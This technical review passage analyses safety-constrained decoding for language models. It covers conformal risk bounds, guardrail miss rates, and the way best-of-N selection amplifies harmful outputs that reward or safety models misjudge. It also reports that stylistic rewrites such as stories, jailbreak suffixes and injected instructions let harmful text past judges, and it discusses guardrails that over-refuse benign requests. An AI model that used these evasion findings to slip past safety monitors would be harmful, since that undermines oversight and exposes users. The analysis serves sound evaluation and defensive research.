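Kang and colleagues also make a claim about which answers the decoder produces. The restricted output distribution is the base distribution p with every rejected answer removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to one:

$$p_G(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\mathbf{1}[G(y)=1]}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,\mathbf{1}[G(y')=1]}$$

Here G(y) = 1 means the guardrail accepts y. Rejection sampling of complete answers gives exactly this distribution but can take a very long time. By Theorem 3, claim-by-claim backtracking also gives it, provided that a rejected passage always makes the whole answer unacceptable and that the decoder does not use its noisy resampling.

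The theorem is wrong, because the decoder rewrites only the latest claim. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) illustrates the same problem in another setting. A model writes three binary digits at random, and exactly one must be a 1. The acceptable strings are 001, 010 and 100, and each should have a probability of 1/3. Enforcing the rule digit by digit instead gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, because half of all strings still begin with a 1, although only one acceptable string does. If each digit counts as a claim, C-SafeGen's backtracking gives the same skewed result, even though all the theorem's assumptions hold.

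The proof sums a geometric series incorrectly. Let u be the probability that the guardrail rejects the next claim, and v the probability that the model writes one particular acceptable claim. The probability of writing it after k rejections is uᵏv, and these terms add up to v/(1 − u). The appendix multiplies each term by an extra factor of 1 − u, so its sum is v and the distortion disappears.

This distortion can affect safety. Suppose an answer is equally likely to open with claim A, which leads towards a dangerous subject, or claim B, which doesn't, and the guardrail accepts both claims. Of every 100 continuations of A, the guardrail rejects 80, all harmful, and accepts 20, of which ten are harmful. Of every 100 continuations of B, it rejects ten, all harmful, and accepts 90, all harmless. If the decoder restarts from the prompt after each rejection, about 9 per cent of released answers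 are harmful. If it rewrites only the second claim, half the released answers still begin with A, and 25 per cent of all released answers are harmful. The guardrail accepts every released answer in both cases, so its scores need not differ. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) identifies the general cause, which is that the decoder commits to an opening even when the most probable continuations of that opening are errors.

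Theorem 1 does not depend on Theorem 3. Its calibration sample comes from the decoder that actually runs, whatever distribution that decoder produces.

### The tests on AdvBench and JailbreakBench

Kang and colleagues tested C-SafeGen on AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, adding suffixes optimized to break the tested model's safeguards. They used two Llama-3.1 models, listed as having 8 and 13 billion parameters, and compared six ways of generating text, including ordinary sampling, safety prompts and choosing the safest of ten answers. Claim-by-claim decoding had the lowest average risk and the lowest upper limit on risk throughout, and the limits were close to the observed averages. It took about 7 seconds per prompt, compared with more than 40 for choosing among ten answers.

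This comparison used ShieldGemma-9B as the guardrail, although the paper's default is LlamaGuard3-8B. ShieldGemma both steered the decoder and supplied the risk scores, and none of the results involves human labels. The agreement between limits and averages supports the statistics, but it is not evidence about ShieldGemma's accuracy on these outputs.

A low risk score is also partly built into the method. With a two-way guardrail and a threshold of 0.8, the decoder accepts text only when its "safe" score is above 0.9, so all the text up to the last claim boundary must have a risk below 0.1, even without a calibration sample. In a separate test with a target of 0.10, every certified setting stayed below the target, and stricter thresholds gave lower and steadier risks. The acceptance rule would produce this pattern even if the guardrail were inaccurate.

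### Calibrating a penalty instead of a bound

Chittepu and colleagues use their calibration sample for a different purpose: to choose λ, the weight on the learned cost in their 2026 decoding method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA). With r for the reward, the theory concerns a tilted version of the base distribution p:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \propto p(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,\hat c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

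A larger β keeps the answers closer to the base distribution. Raising λ never raises the mean cost, so a binary search can find the λ at which the mean cost equals the budget. In the experiments, the mean cost was estimated from 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each.

Chittepu and colleagues call the result exact for methods that choose among complete answers, but this needs some qualification for best-of-N, because the size of its tilt depends on N, whereas the tilt in the formula depends on β. They advise making N at least as large as the number of calibration answers per prompt, because a smaller batch moves less far from the base distribution. With N = 20 on Llama-3.2-3B, the method met every budget that the model could reach. A budget of −4 gave a mean learned cost of −4.13, but the model could not reach a budget of −5.

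Their finite-sample theorem limits the error in λ but gives no confidence limit for the mean cost. Its constants are so large that, even when β and the bounds on reward, cost and λ are all 1, its conditions require more than nine million answers per calibration prompt. To get a usable confidence statement, a developer could run the calibrated decoder on new prompts and apply a bound like C-SafeGen's to the costs, though the statement would still be about the learned cost.

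### Human labels in place of scores

If annotators judge the calibration outputs, the same calculation bounds the share of outputs that annotators would call harmful. When they find nothing harmful in 500 outputs, the 95 per cent upper limit on that share is again 0.6 per cent. Harmful outputs that the guardrail misses are counted, so a guardrail that calls everything safe does not lower the limit.

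Labels can also set the guardrail's threshold. Zhang and colleagues' Conf-Guard scores a conversation after every turn and halts it when the score crosses a threshold. To stop a share γ of attacks before the first unsafe response, it needs a threshold that does so for at least (n + 1)γ of n labelled attacks. For γ = 0.95, this means 58 of 60 attacks or 19 of 19. With fewer than 19 labelled attacks, the only valid threshold halts every conversation at the start.

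The guarantee holds even for a useless guardrail, which then has to halt nearly every conversation. Developers and users will notice its errors because they appear as refusals of harmless requests. Limiting these refusals can let many attacks through. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 5 per cent of benign conversations to be halted, 19.8 per cent of attacks built from human red-teamers' prompts got through, rising to 47.2 per cent when the target model was instructed to comply. Language models produced most of the labels in their experiments, with a manual check.

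Even a perfect guardrail must withhold some outputs if the share that is harmful exceeds the permitted limit. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) derives the minimum share that any method must withhold if it can only release or withhold an output. If annotators would call 10 per cent of all outputs harmful and the limit is 1 per cent of released outputs, the method must withhold at least (0.10 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or 9.1 per cent, of all outputs.

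To lower the upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs to 0.1 per cent, annotators must check about 3,000 outputs and find none harmful. A limit of 0.01 per cent requires about 30,000. If annotators find one harmful output among 500 instead of none, the exact binomial limit rises from 0.6 to about 0.9 per cent. A guardrail can rescore new outputs automatically, but people must label outputs again when developers change the decoder, because its outputs change.

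Choosing a cutoff can require far more labels than checking a finished decoder. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, calibrate a cutoff on a machine score against human ratings to limit the average rating of, say, the worst tenth of cases. For large samples, the guarantee holds no matter how poorly the machine score tracks the ratings. But the method uses the worst human rating among the candidate answers below each possible cutoff, so raters must score every candidate. The experiment had 6,000 calibration prompts with up to 32 candidates each, or as many as 192,000 answers to rate. Chen and colleagues replaced the human raters with a toxicity classifier, Detoxify, and used a deliberately biased version of it as the machine score. The less the two agreed, the more answers the decoder had to sample before one passed.

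Small labelled samples give loose and variable bounds, and *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) tries to tighten them with model predictions on unlabelled data. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, combine a few human labels with many verdicts from a language model acting as a judge. They use the human labels to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad outputs it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good outputs it flags. A limit α on the true failure rate then becomes a limit on the rate of flags:

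$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

In simulations by Feng and colleagues, with a 25 per cent limit on harmful outputs, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, a good judge made it easier to certify models that met the limit. Strict limits are much harder to certify. If the limit is 1 per cent and the judge flags 80 per cent of harmful outputs and 5 per cent of harmless ones, the permitted flag rate is 5.75 per cent, while a completely harmless model would have a rate of 5 per cent. With 100 human labels, the standard error of the estimated false positive rate is about two percentage points, much larger than the 0.75-point gap between those rates. By their formula, even a harmless model needs more than 2,200 human labels before it can be expected to pass. Without a judge, 299 human-labelled outputs would be enough to certify the same limit if none were harmful.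 Feng and colleagues also caution that any bias in the human labels carries over to the certificate.

Even with labels, future prompts may not resemble the calibration prompts. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier trained on ordinary prompts was 79 per cent accurate on such prompts and 59 per cent accurate on adversarial rewrites. Zhang and colleagues calibrated Conf-Guard on some attack strategies and tested it on others, and the guarantee held in most but not all cases. Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them to another, for tasks such as question answering, where the correct answers are known. When the base error rate on the new data was above the target, a fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

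## When a bound on the learned cost becomes a bound on harm

Labelling a decoder's outputs directly bounds labelled harm, but annotators have to label new outputs whenever developers change the decoder. The alternative is to measure the cost model's errors once, on outputs from the base model, and work out how steering changes their effect. That effect depends on how often the cost model is wrong on base outputs and how strongly the decoder favours the outputs that the cost model misjudges.

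### Harm that passes a filter

The simplest decoder draws complete answers from the base model until the guardrail accepts one. For a given prompt, let h be the share of base answers that are harmful. Let m be the miss rate, the share of harmful answers that the guardrail accepts, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that it rejects. Then

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{released}) = \frac{P(\text{harmful and accepted})}{P(\text{accepted})} = \frac{hm}{hm+(1-h)(1-f)}$$

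Suppose a guardrail has a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. The table shows the results for a jailbreak prompt, which makes the base model answer harmfully nine times in ten, and for an ordinary prompt.

| | Jailbreak prompt | Ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of base answers | 90% | 1% |
| Harmful and accepted | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 |
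| Harmless and accepted | 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.098 | 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702 |
| Accepted in total | 0.143 | 0.9707 |
| Harmful share of released answers | 31% | 0.05% |
| Average draws per released answer | 7.0 | 1.03 |

The guardrail is equally accurate on both prompts and accepts every released answer, so a certificate computed from its verdicts would be the same for both, even though their harm rates differ by a factor of about 600.

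Resampling produces the formula because each rejection leads to another draw, in which the guardrail may miss a harmful answer. Let q be the probability that it accepts a draw. The chance that the decoder releases a harmful answer on draw k is (1 − q)^(k−1) hm, and these terms add up to hm/q. The average number of draws is 1/q, as Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *ROC-n-reroll*. The released answers follow the restricted output distribution that Kang and colleagues wanted C-SafeGen to produce.

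If the decoder refused after the first rejection instead, only 4.5 per cent of jailbreak requests would get a harmful answer, and 86 per cent would get a refusal. With up to N draws, the share that get a harmful answer is

$$\frac{hm}{q}\Big(1-(1-q)^N\Big)$$

which is 17 per cent for five draws and 30 per cent for 20. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the matching formula for correct answers, and *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes the same growth in false acceptances on difficult prompts. A user who keeps resubmitting a refused request has the same effect as a decoder that resamples, so refusing protects less if users can retry freely.

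Pooling prompts in an evaluation can hide the problem. Suppose that half of all requests are jailbreaks of this kind and half are ordinary. Dividing the accepted harmful answers by all the accepted answers gives 4.1 per cent. This figure gives the jailbreaks little weight because the guardrail rejects most answers to them. But a decoder that resamples gives every request one answer, so half the answers go to jailbreaks, and the true harmful share is the average of 31 per cent and 0.05 per cent, or nearly 16 per cent. In Iyengar's experiments on mathematics and science questions, forecasts showed a related bias when they used one average accuracy for a judge whose accuracy varied with task difficulty.

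The miss rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested language models as both solvers and verifiers on mathematics, logic and factual questions. For 144 pairs of models, they let the solver try up to ten times until the verifier accepted an answer. The formula predicted the actual gain in accuracy more closely at ten attempts than at three, as expected, because it describes the limit of unlimited resampling. They also found that better solvers wrongly accept more answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly fewer from other families. None of these tasks concerned safety, but a developer whose guardrail and language model share an origin still has reason to measure m on that language model's own answers.

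### From squared error to expected harm

Most decoders do more than accept or reject. A more general bound compares the steered distribution π with the base distribution p. It takes true harm c* to lie between 0 and 1, puts the learned cost ĉ on the same scale, and uses two numbers:

$$C=\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{p(y)}, \qquad \varepsilon^2=\sum_y p(y)\,\big(\hat c(y)-c^*(y)\big)^2$$

The coverage coefficient C equals 1 when the decoder leaves the base distribution alone, and it grows as the decoder concentrates on answers that the base model rarely writes. The other number, ε², is the cost model's mean squared error on base outputs. Expected harm after steering is

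$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c^*]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat c]+\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)}}\cdot\sqrt{p(y)}\,\big(c^*(y)-\hat c(y)\big)$$

The sum is just the average of c* − ĉ under π, with √p inserted above and below. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. The two sums of squares here are C and ε², so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c^*]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat c]+\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

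For the filter, ĉ is 0 for accepted answers and 1 for rejected ones. Released answers therefore have a learned cost of zero, and C equals 1/q, the average number of draws. On the jailbreak prompt, C is about 7. Misses contribute 0.045 to ε² and false alarms contribute 0.002, so ε² is 0.047. The bound on harm is √(7 × 0.047), or about 57 per cent, while the actual rate is 31 per cent.

On the ordinary prompt, the bound is 14 per cent, while the actual rate of harm is 0.05 per cent. Nearly all of ε² on this prompt comes from false alarms, which cannot cause harm. The derivation still works if ε² includes only the outputs whose cost the model underestimates, and the bound then falls to 2.3 per cent. For a filter, this one-sided bound is always the square root of the actual rate, so it overstates the rate by the largest factor when harm is rare.

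Tighter bounds exist for filters. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) considers a guardrail that gives each answer a safety score between 0 and 1 and accepts scores of at least b. Every harmful answer it accepts has a squared error of at least b², so the harmful share of accepted answers is at most ε²/(b²q). With b = 1, the limit for the jailbreak prompt is 33 per cent, close to the actual share of 31 per cent. With b = 0.5, the same ε² would give a limit four times as high.

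Another bound uses W, the largest factor by which steering multiplies any answer's probability, or the maximum of π(y)/p(y). The rate of released misses is at most W times the share of misses among base outputs. For the filter, W is 1/q and the bound is exact.

All of these bounds require ĉ and c* to be in the same units. Scores from the cost models of Dai and colleagues are not in the units of c*, so a budget on their sum does not correspond to any budget on c*. Sriraman and Block criticize squared error because doubling every score changes ε² but not which answer best-of-N picks. They instead measure how often the learned score misorders two answers from the base model. Under that measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for producing answers that beat the base model's in comparisons. But correct ordering is not enough for a safety budget, because a cost model could order every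 pair correctly and still score most of the harmful answers below the budget.

Moving from learned cost to harm also weakens the guarantee. An almost-sure theorem like the one for InferenceGuard limits the learned cost of every output, but √(Cε²) limits only the average error, so the combined result bounds only average harm, or the rate of harm if c* is always 0 or 1. Bounding the harm of every output would require a limit on how far ĉ underestimates c* on every output the decoder could release, and no finite sample of labels can establish such a limit.

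Developers can measure the cost model's error only against labels, so they can't directly observe how far the labels are from true harm. The model's root mean squared error ε is at most the error between its scores and the labels plus the error between the labels and true harm. If the labels are wrong on 1 per cent of base outputs, the second error is √0.01, or 0.1. With C at 7, that adds as much as 26 percentage points to the bound.

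### How far decoders move from the base model

For best-of-N, C has an exact formula if no two answers tie. An answer whose score beats a share u of base answers becomes N u^(N−1) times as likely, and averaging the square of this factor gives C = N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. If a decoder selects partial answers in stages, the coefficients multiply. The table shows how small ε² must be to keep √(Cε²) at 5 per cent. If the cost model and true harm both take only the values 0 and 1, ε² is the error rate.

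| Decoder | C | Error rate needed on base outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that accepts 14.3% of draws | 7 | 1 in 2,800 |
| Best of 10 | 5.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Best of 500 | 250 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Best of 128 continuations, in each of four stages | 17 million | 1 in 7 billion |

The last row is for a simplified version of InferenceGuard's search, which keeps several continuations at each stage. Its bound is useless in practice, so accuracy on base outputs cannot certify such a search. This does not mean the decoder is dangerous, because the calculation allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors.

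LARA, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, uses an exponential tilt that can multiply an answer's probability by up to exp(S/β), where S is the range of the combined score and a larger β means a weaker tilt. With S = 5 and β = 1, this factor can reach about 150. Keeping the learned cost ĉ within budget therefore guarantees little about the true cost c* unless β is large or the cost model is very accurate.

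Even for the simple filter, a certificate based on base outputs needs W times as many labels as one based on released answers. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of released answers to the jailbreak prompt are harmful, annotators would have to find no misses among about 2,100 base outputs, or no harmful answers among 299 released ones. Labelling base outputs saves work only if developers reuse the labels for several decoders.

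### Over-optimization of a learned score

The worst case in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound occurs when the cost model underestimates most on exactly the answers that steering makes more likely. Experiments with reward models suggest that selection does find such errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its verdicts. They then optimized against the proxies, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N, it followed the curve

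$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to LARA's). The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further selection makes answers worse by the gold standard. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Making the language model larger hardly changed the point at which the decline began.

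Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much of this loss any algorithm could avoid. Their algorithms can draw base answers and see each one's learned reward and base probability. They measure success by how far the true reward falls short of that of a comparator, some better distribution of answers that the algorithm tries to match. Here C is the coverage coefficient of the comparator, not of the steered distribution. For any algorithm and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, they construct a case in which the shortfall is at least

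$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With C = 16 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.1 on a scale where rewards can reach 1. No selection rule can avoid this loss in every case, because the algorithm's observations do not show where the reward model is wrong.

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the shortfall with two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and taking 1 as the largest reward, it is

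$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first part shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second part grows, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain a rare answer that the reward model badly overrates. They show that this second effect does occur, since for every large enough N there is a case in which the shortfall is of order √(Nε²). Even the best choice of N can leave a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound is of order ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* similarly concludes that, for best-of-N with a learned cost, letting N grow without limit may no longer be optimal when the reward and cost models contain errors.

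Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the single winner with a weighted draw. It gives each answer the weight

$$w(y)=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\}$$

where r̂ is the learned reward, and it chooses λ so that the weights average 1. Suppose that four answers have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. With β = 1, λ is 2.5, and the algorithm releases the top answer 87.5 per cent of the time and the next one 12.5 per cent. With β = 4, λ is −1, and the top answer's share falls to 44 per cent. Best-of-N would release it every time. Because the weights grow only in proportion to the reward, a few overrated answers cannot take over the distribution, however many candidates the algorithm draws. With β tuned to C and ε, the shortfall matches the lower bound up to a constant. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds for every N above a certain size.

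They tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with Phi-3-Mini as the base model and up to 8,192 draws. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with the base model alone.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.61 | +0.87 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.10 | +5.61 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.12 | +12.03 |
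| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.12 | +12.44 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than a single unselected answer, and the pessimistic method did about as well as one. With the two strongest, the methods were about equal, although Huang and colleagues had picked the best β for the pessimistic method. The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Later methods address the same problem with less computation. Sriraman and Block propose a simpler form of regularization and prove that its performance, judged by pairwise comparisons, does not decline as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism using a single reward model without retraining it.

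More training data postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A proxy learns about them from M pairwise comparisons, and the decoder may move a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most K from the base model. The gain in true reward is then at most

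$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2\rho M)\}}$$

where ρ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the ceiling and may do harm. Doubling the useful amount of optimization takes roughly the square of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues fitted curves of this form to experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and the curves explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

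### A safety filter followed by a reward model

The experiments so far concern rewards, but Wachi and colleagues study the same effect in a decoder with a safety model. The decoder draws N answers, discards those the safety model rejects and releases the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. They separate contamination, the harmful share of the accepted answers, from amplification, the extra harm that arises when the reward model scores the harmful ones higher.

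Choosing the accepted answer with the highest learned reward can greatly increase the rate of harm, even when few harmful answers pass the guardrail. Suppose that 1 per cent of all draws are harmful, pass the guardrail and earn a higher learned reward than any harmless answer. The decoder releases a harmful answer whenever the batch contains one of these, which happens 63 per cent of the time for N = 100 and 99 per cent for N = 500. Picking an accepted answer at random would keep the harmful share constant as N grows. Wachi and colleagues prove that the rate of harm tends to 100 per cent as N grows if harmful accepted answers are sufficiently overrepresented at the very top of the reward scale. This can happen even when the average errors of both models are arbitrarily small.

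Wachi and colleagues' language-model experiment used 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, and the reward model from PKU-Alignment's Beaver project ranked them. The harmful share of released answers rose from 9.1 per cent at N = 1 to 13.4 per cent at N = 256. When they replaced the reward model with Skywork but kept the same answers and filter, the share fell to 6.8 per cent.

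The difference came entirely from ranking. At N = 256, both versions released harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of prompts because no harmless answer had passed the filter. A harmful answer outranked a harmless one on 11.7 per cent of prompts with Beaver and 5.3 per cent with Skywork. These figures rely on the HarmBench classifier, another trained model, to identify harmful answers. The experiment therefore measures disagreement between two classifiers and doesn't count harmful answers that both miss.

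Wachi and colleagues also apply the pessimistic weighting of Huang and colleagues to the accepted answers. If κ is the harmful share of accepted answers and C′ is the coverage coefficient relative to those answers, the harmful share after selection is at most

$$\kappa+\sqrt{(C'-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

The weighting limits C′ for every N, but it doesn't change κ, which the guardrail sets. It can also be less safe than plain selection. With Skywork, it released harmful answers 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.8 per cent for plain selection, because Skywork's ranking favoured harmless answers and the weighting reduced the ranking's influence.

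### When selection does no damage

Selection is harmless under a condition on the score itself. Let η(s) be the probability that a base answer to a given prompt is harmful when its learned cost is s. Suppose that the decoder draws complete answers from the base model and chooses among them by learned cost alone. It then treats all answers with the same score alike, so η stays the same after steering, and

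$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c^*]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta(\hat c)]$$

If η(s) is at most s for every score s, a bound on the mean learned cost also bounds the rate of harm, without a coverage coefficient, however strongly the decoder selects. If η never rises as the score falls, drawing more candidates never increases the rate of harm, because a larger batch only shifts the released answers towards lower scores.

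Dorner and colleagues prove the second result using the ROC curve, which plots the share of good answers that a verifier accepts against the share of bad ones as its threshold varies. If every answer is either right or wrong and the curve is concave, best-of-N never gets worse as N grows. The curve is concave exactly when η falls steadily, so that as the threshold gets stricter, the remaining answers are at least as likely to be good. When the curve is not concave, some answers with very good scores are worse than answers with middling ones, and best-of-N selects them when N is large.

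The condition must hold for each prompt separately, because best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and a score can look well calibrated across a dataset yet rank the answers to one jailbreak badly. The condition fails when the decoder also maximizes a helpfulness score, because the decoder then no longer treats answers of equal learned cost alike. It also fails when the decoder is steered token by token, because steering changes which complete answers the decoder reaches.

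Even where the condition holds, harm need not fall to zero. As N grows, the rate of harm approaches η at the lowest scores, so if 2 per cent of the lowest-scoring answers are harmful, best-of-N will settle at 2 per cent. Dorner and colleagues show that results at small N cannot reveal this limit. For any best-of-N results up to some batch size, there are scoring functions that match them as closely as one likes but approach 100 per cent correct answers as N grows, and others that match them as closely but approach zero. In one of their GSM8K experiments, several verifiers performed almost identically up to three samples and then diverged.

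Ordinary test sets have the same weakness. Best-of-500 mostly releases answers from the best-scoring 0.2 per cent of the base distribution, and a random sample of 1,000 labelled base answers contains about two of those. To estimate η for the answers the decoder will release, annotators have to label answers that the cost model rates safest.

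## How often trained harm models disagree with people

Any bound on harm that relies on a learned score needs an error rate for that score, and published error rates for the same guardrail vary widely. Llama Guard 3 missed 4 per cent of harmful outputs in one test and 46 per cent in another. Much of the difference comes from which outputs the researchers labelled, so readers need to know how the outputs were sampled to interpret a miss rate.

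### Outputs that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares trained judges with people on 6,642 human-labelled outputs. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They sent the requests either unaltered or through one of four attack methods. Human labellers scored each output from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. Because the labellers scored compliance, instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

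The four judges were Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and the HarmBench classifier, which Wachi and colleagues used to count harmful answers. The main comparison used 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful for every pairing of attack and model, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. On unaltered requests, the HarmBench classifier judged 45 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs correctly and 58 per cent of Gemma-27B's. Accuracy also varied by topic, but averaged only 70 per cent even on the 41 requests where the judges did best. Changing the score at which an output counts as harmful would not have helped much. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a harmful output scored above a harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

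These results depend heavily on how the researchers picked outputs for labelling. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, first scored every output, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. The researchers filtered this way because most attacks fail, and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget.

The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs (78 per cent) and 5,205 harmless ones (22 per cent), but 1,437 is 22 per cent of the 6,642 total. The percentages must be swapped, because the paper also reports that the number of outputs falls with each step from score 1 to score 5. Scores of 3 to 5 can make up at most 60 per cent of the total under that pattern, so they cannot account for 78 per cent. Nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in the labelled sample were therefore false alarms.

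The sampling makes the other judges' false-alarm rates higher than they would be on all outputs. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 50 of 1,000 harmless outputs, and a second judge flags 30 of those 50 and 10 of the other 950. The second judge's false-alarm rate is then 60 per cent in the labelled sample but 4 per cent overall.

The measured miss rates are probably too low. Annotators never saw the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, and other judges are likely to miss many of the same ones. The judges' errors overlapped, with one judge's accuracy falling from 54 to 17 per cent on outputs that the other three all got wrong. This overlap also weakens the common practice of checking a safe decoder by scoring its outputs with a second guardrail. Accuracy near 50 per cent does not imply many misses, since a judge that flags everything in a balanced set is right half the time and misses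 no harmful outputs.

The study offers indirect evidence that choosing answers by a model's judgment also selects for that model's errors. One attack draws up to 10,000 answers and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest apparent success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Resampling until a guardrail accepts an answer similarly selects for harmful answers that the guardrail misses.

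### The same content in another style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether presentation alone changes a judge's verdict. They took 100 labelled outputs, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A human annotator's labels for the new versions matched the original labels at least 99 per cent of the time. The table shows the share of harmful outputs that each judge missed.

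| Judge | Original | Rewritten as a story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |

The largest increase was 24 percentage points, or 12 of the 50 harmful outputs. Bulleted lists hardly changed the miss rates. In separate tests, Eiras and colleagues altered outputs specifically to mislead the judges, and in some of these tests a judge passed every harmful output.

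The ordinary style changes matter more for decoding because they don't require an attacker. If a decoder also maximizes a learned reward that gives higher scores to narrative answers, the guardrail's miss rate can rise above the rate the developers measured.

### Miss rates of current guardrails

*RealGuard* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) compared current guardrails on about 7,800 labelled responses from five datasets. Qwen3Guard has a middle category for controversial content, which its strict setting counts as unsafe.

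| Guardrail | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 46% |
| WildGuard | 28% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), loose setting | 26% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), strict setting | 17% |
| RealGuard (8 billion) | 17% |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 14% |

In the jailbreak example for the filter formula, an assumed miss rate of 5 per cent made 31 per cent of released answers harmful. With everything else unchanged, the harmful share would be 61 per cent at a miss rate of 17 per cent and 81 per cent at a miss rate of 47 per cent.

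An average over datasets hides large differences between them. Llama Guard 3's F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 90 out of 100 on one dataset and 45 on SafeRLHF. Some of this gap may come from different rules for what counts as harmful, since a guardrail trained under one rule will seem to make errors when judged by another.

How often a model disagrees with people also depends on the kind of harm. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 15 per cent of a curated set of violations, but 46 per cent of attacks that plant instructions in material an AI agent reads. Its false-alarm rates were similar, at 9 and 10 per cent.

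Other results are much more favourable. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), small versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98 per cent of harmful medical queries. ShieldGemma blocked only 1.3 per cent of harmless clinical queries, and Llama Guard 6.4 per cent. OpenAI's moderation service blocked just 46 per cent of the harmful queries. These figures are for users' queries, whereas a decoding guarantee covers outputs.

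Benchmark errors can also make a guardrail look worse than it is. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt classifier that missed 9.5 per cent of the prompts labelled harmful in English benchmarks. Its developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors and concluded that 77 per cent of the apparent misses were harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful, such as a request for a joke about men. Correcting these labels reduced the miss rate to 3.1 per cent.

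That example is convincing, but the developers judged every case by their own written policy and reviewed only cases where the classifier and the benchmark disagreed. A harmful prompt that both called safe would not have been counted as a miss, so the review could lower the measured miss rate but never raise it. The classifier's performance also varied by language. On a separate multilingual benchmark, the smaller version missed 0.3 per cent of harmful prompts in English and 8.7 per cent in Southeast Asian languages, where it also flagged 63 per cent of safe prompts.

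### Real conversations

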